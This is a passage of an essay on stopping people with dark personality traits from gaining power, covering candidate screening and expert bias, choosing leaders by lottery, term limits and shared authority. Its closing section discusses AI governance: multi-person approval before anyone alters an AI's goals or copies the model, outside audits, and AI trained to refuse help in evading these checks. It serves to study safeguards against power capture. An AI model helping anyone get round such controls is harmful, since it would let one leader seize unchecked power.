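Anyone who could bar political candidates would partly decide who rules. Iran's Guardian Council vets candidates for president and has repeatedly excluded reformists. A psychological test would give such a body a scientific excuse for excluding people. Soviet psychiatrists declared healthy dissidents mentally ill and confined them to hospitals, and Althaus and Baumann worry that governments might falsely label opponents as psychopaths. People with dark traits might also be the most eager to run the screening body.

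Experts can be biased without being corrupt. *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* reports an experiment in which researchers paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders from the same files. Those who believed they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than those who believed they were working for the defence, by up to .85 standard deviations.

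Real trials show a similar pattern. Palo Alto University's *What Should Forensic Psychologists Know About PCL-R Training for Field Reliability Challenges* describes research on trials of sex offenders in which experts for opposing sides scored the same people on Hare's checklist, probably the most respected measure of psychopathy. Their agreement was only .39, where 1 is perfect, and the differences favoured the side that had hired each expert. If a party paid for its own candidate's assessment, the score would probably favour the candidate.

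Drawing the assessors by lot from a large pool and paying them from a fund that no candidate controls would reduce this bias. Keeping the results confidential would protect people whom the test wrongly flags, but it would also make rigging harder for outsiders to notice. The assessment has to happen before the candidate takes power, because a ruler can dismiss his assessors.

### Choosing leaders by lot

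If fierce competition favours dark traits, choosing leaders by lottery from all citizens should make those traits about as common among leaders as among the public. A lottery might also keep leaders humble, because they would know they had been lucky. Berger and colleagues tested the effect on humility with 864 students in groups of six. Everyone answered 30 general-knowledge questions. In some groups the top scorer became leader, in others a lottery picked the leader from all six members, and in the rest it picked from the top three scorers.

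The leader then divided money between himself and five followers. He could split it equally, take slightly more than the others, or choose one of two selfish splits. The greedier one gave him 370 points and each follower 10. The researchers called leaders overconfident if they overestimated how many questions they had answered correctly.

| | Top scorer leads | Lot among all six | Lot among the top three |
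|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders' average number of correct answers | 15.5 | 11.8 | 12.1 |
| Overconfident leaders who chose a selfish split | 11 of 28 | 6 of 17 | 3 of 25 |
| Other leaders who chose a selfish split | 4 of 20 | 8 of 31 | 10 of 23 |
| All leaders who chose a selfish split | 15 of 48 | 14 of 48 | 13 of 48 |

Berger and colleagues stress their results for overconfident leaders. Among leaders well above average in overconfidence, they estimate that 42% of those who won a competition were selfish, compared with 32% of those picked by lot from the whole group and 10% of those picked by lot from the top three. But the other leaders showed the opposite pattern, so leaders as a whole behaved about equally selfishly however they were chosen. Berger and colleagues leave this opposite pattern to future research because their theory concerns only overconfident people. The pattern still matters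 for deciding whether to adopt lotteries, because a lottery would pick both kinds of leader.

The main result is also hard to interpret because students estimated their scores after learning whether they had become leader. Someone who has just heard that she had the top score will naturally guess high, so the overconfident leaders in the three conditions may have been different sorts of people. Drawing leaders from a shortlist also did little to reduce overconfidence itself. Of those leaders, 52% overestimated their scores, compared with 58% of competition winners.

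The loss of competence was clearer. Leaders chosen by lot from the top three answered 3.4 fewer questions correctly than competition winners. In a larger country or company, the top three candidates might be almost equally able, which would make the loss small.

But the experiment did not measure dark traits, and a small shortlist would hardly reduce selection for them. With the earlier correlation of .16, very high scorers would make up about 7% of people ranked first out of 1,000 and just over 6% of those ranked in the top three. A lottery among all citizens would do much more, but people who crave power may be less likely to decline if they win. A lottery also wouldn't stop holding office from changing the winner. Bendahan's student leaders got their power at random, and many still abused it.

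Historically, drawing lots also made appointments harder to manipulate, and this use may be more valuable. Powerful families had long interfered in appointments at the University of Basel. From 1718, whenever a chair had more than three eligible candidates, the university divided its professors by lot into three groups. Each group nominated one candidate by secret vote, and the university chose among the three by lot. Venice also combined lots and votes to choose its doge. Schemers have trouble working out whom to flatter or bribe if they don't know who will decide, so a company could draw its selection committee by lot and still let the members pick the best candidate.

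### Dividing power

Even a perfect test for dark personalities would leave most ordinary abuse in place. In the earlier invented example, excluding every dark ruler would cut massacres from more than 4 per 1,000 rulers to 1 per 1,000, but the share of rulers who steal would fall only from 23% to 20%. A court or parliament that stopped half of all attempts at massacre or theft would halve both, whether the ruler was cruel before taking office or became cruel in it.

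| Remedy | Effect on selection | Effect on what office does to people |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | Excludes some people with dark traits | Almost none |
| Lot among all citizens | Removes most of the advantage of ruthlessness | Might make winners humbler; weak evidence |
| Lot from a short list | Small | Might make winners humbler; weak evidence |
| Term limits | Stop dark leaders from outlasting others | Less time for flattery and habit |
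| Shared authority | Makes office less attractive to people who want sole control | Others can refuse, expose or remove a leader |

Sharing authority makes people with dark traits less likely to gain power, partly because each position offers less of it. In Black's formula for deciding whether to run, someone who wants to dominate others gets less benefit from a committee seat than from ruling alone, while someone who wants better schools may value the seat almost as much. A callous person who gets in anyway needs his colleagues' votes. Those colleagues can tell a decent but flattered leader that he is wrong. Being observed also helps, since Burkina Faso's elected leaders stole less when other people could see the money.

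Term limits prevent a ruthless leader from staying in power longer than others. Suppose one new leader in ten has strong dark traits and that such leaders last 20 years, while others last eight. Dark leaders would then be in charge about 22% of the time. An eight-year limit would cut this to 10%. Leaders would also leave before some of the changes Owen describes, which he says take several years. But a leader in his last term no longer has to please voters, and a strong enough ruler can abolish the limit, as China did for its presidency in 2018 under Xi Jinping.

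Committees can fail too, as when Stalin rose inside a collective leadership by gaining control of appointments. Members need positions that no colleague can take away and independent sources of information, or the most manipulative member will decide what the others know. Althaus and Baumann think that many of the most promising political remedies, such as checks and balances, the separation of powers and democracy itself, probably exist already. If so, defending them may do more good than inventing a test for dark traits.

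### Companies and governments that build advanced AI

Since a leader with advanced AI may no longer need other people to obey, companies would have to build checks into how people use the AI. A company could require approval from several people in different departments before anyone changes the AI's goals or copies the model, and let an outside body read the records. It could also train the AI to refuse to help anyone, including the chief executive, evade these rules.

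Screening makes most sense for the few people whose access could be dangerous. Candidates for top-secret clearance in the United States already accept interviews with their former spouses, colleagues and neighbours. An engineer who is wrongly rejected can work on something else. Althaus and Baumann would also screen people whose feedback trains a very powerful AI, since their values could shape its behaviour. To screen a chief executive, independent directors could hire an outside firm to collect confidential reports from former subordinates. Evidence suggests that dark traits don't make leaders more effective on average, so a company would probably lose little by rejecting the worst cases.

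A government that took over an AI project could put it under a body that answers to the legislature and the courts as well as the president. AI systems that replace soldiers or officials should refuse illegal orders.

Dividing power among several projects is riskier than dividing it within one. Rival projects can restrain each other, but each has its own leader. If each of five leaders had an independent 4% chance of being highly malevolent, there would be an 18% chance that at least one was. The rivals might also skip precautions to win the race. A single shared project avoids that race but would give more power to anyone who captured it.

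The main drawback of shared control is delay, which could be serious during an attack. One answer is to let any member of the governing group stop the AI but require several to start it or extend its powers. A malevolent member could blackmail the others by threatening to stop the AI, but he could not use it to rule alone.
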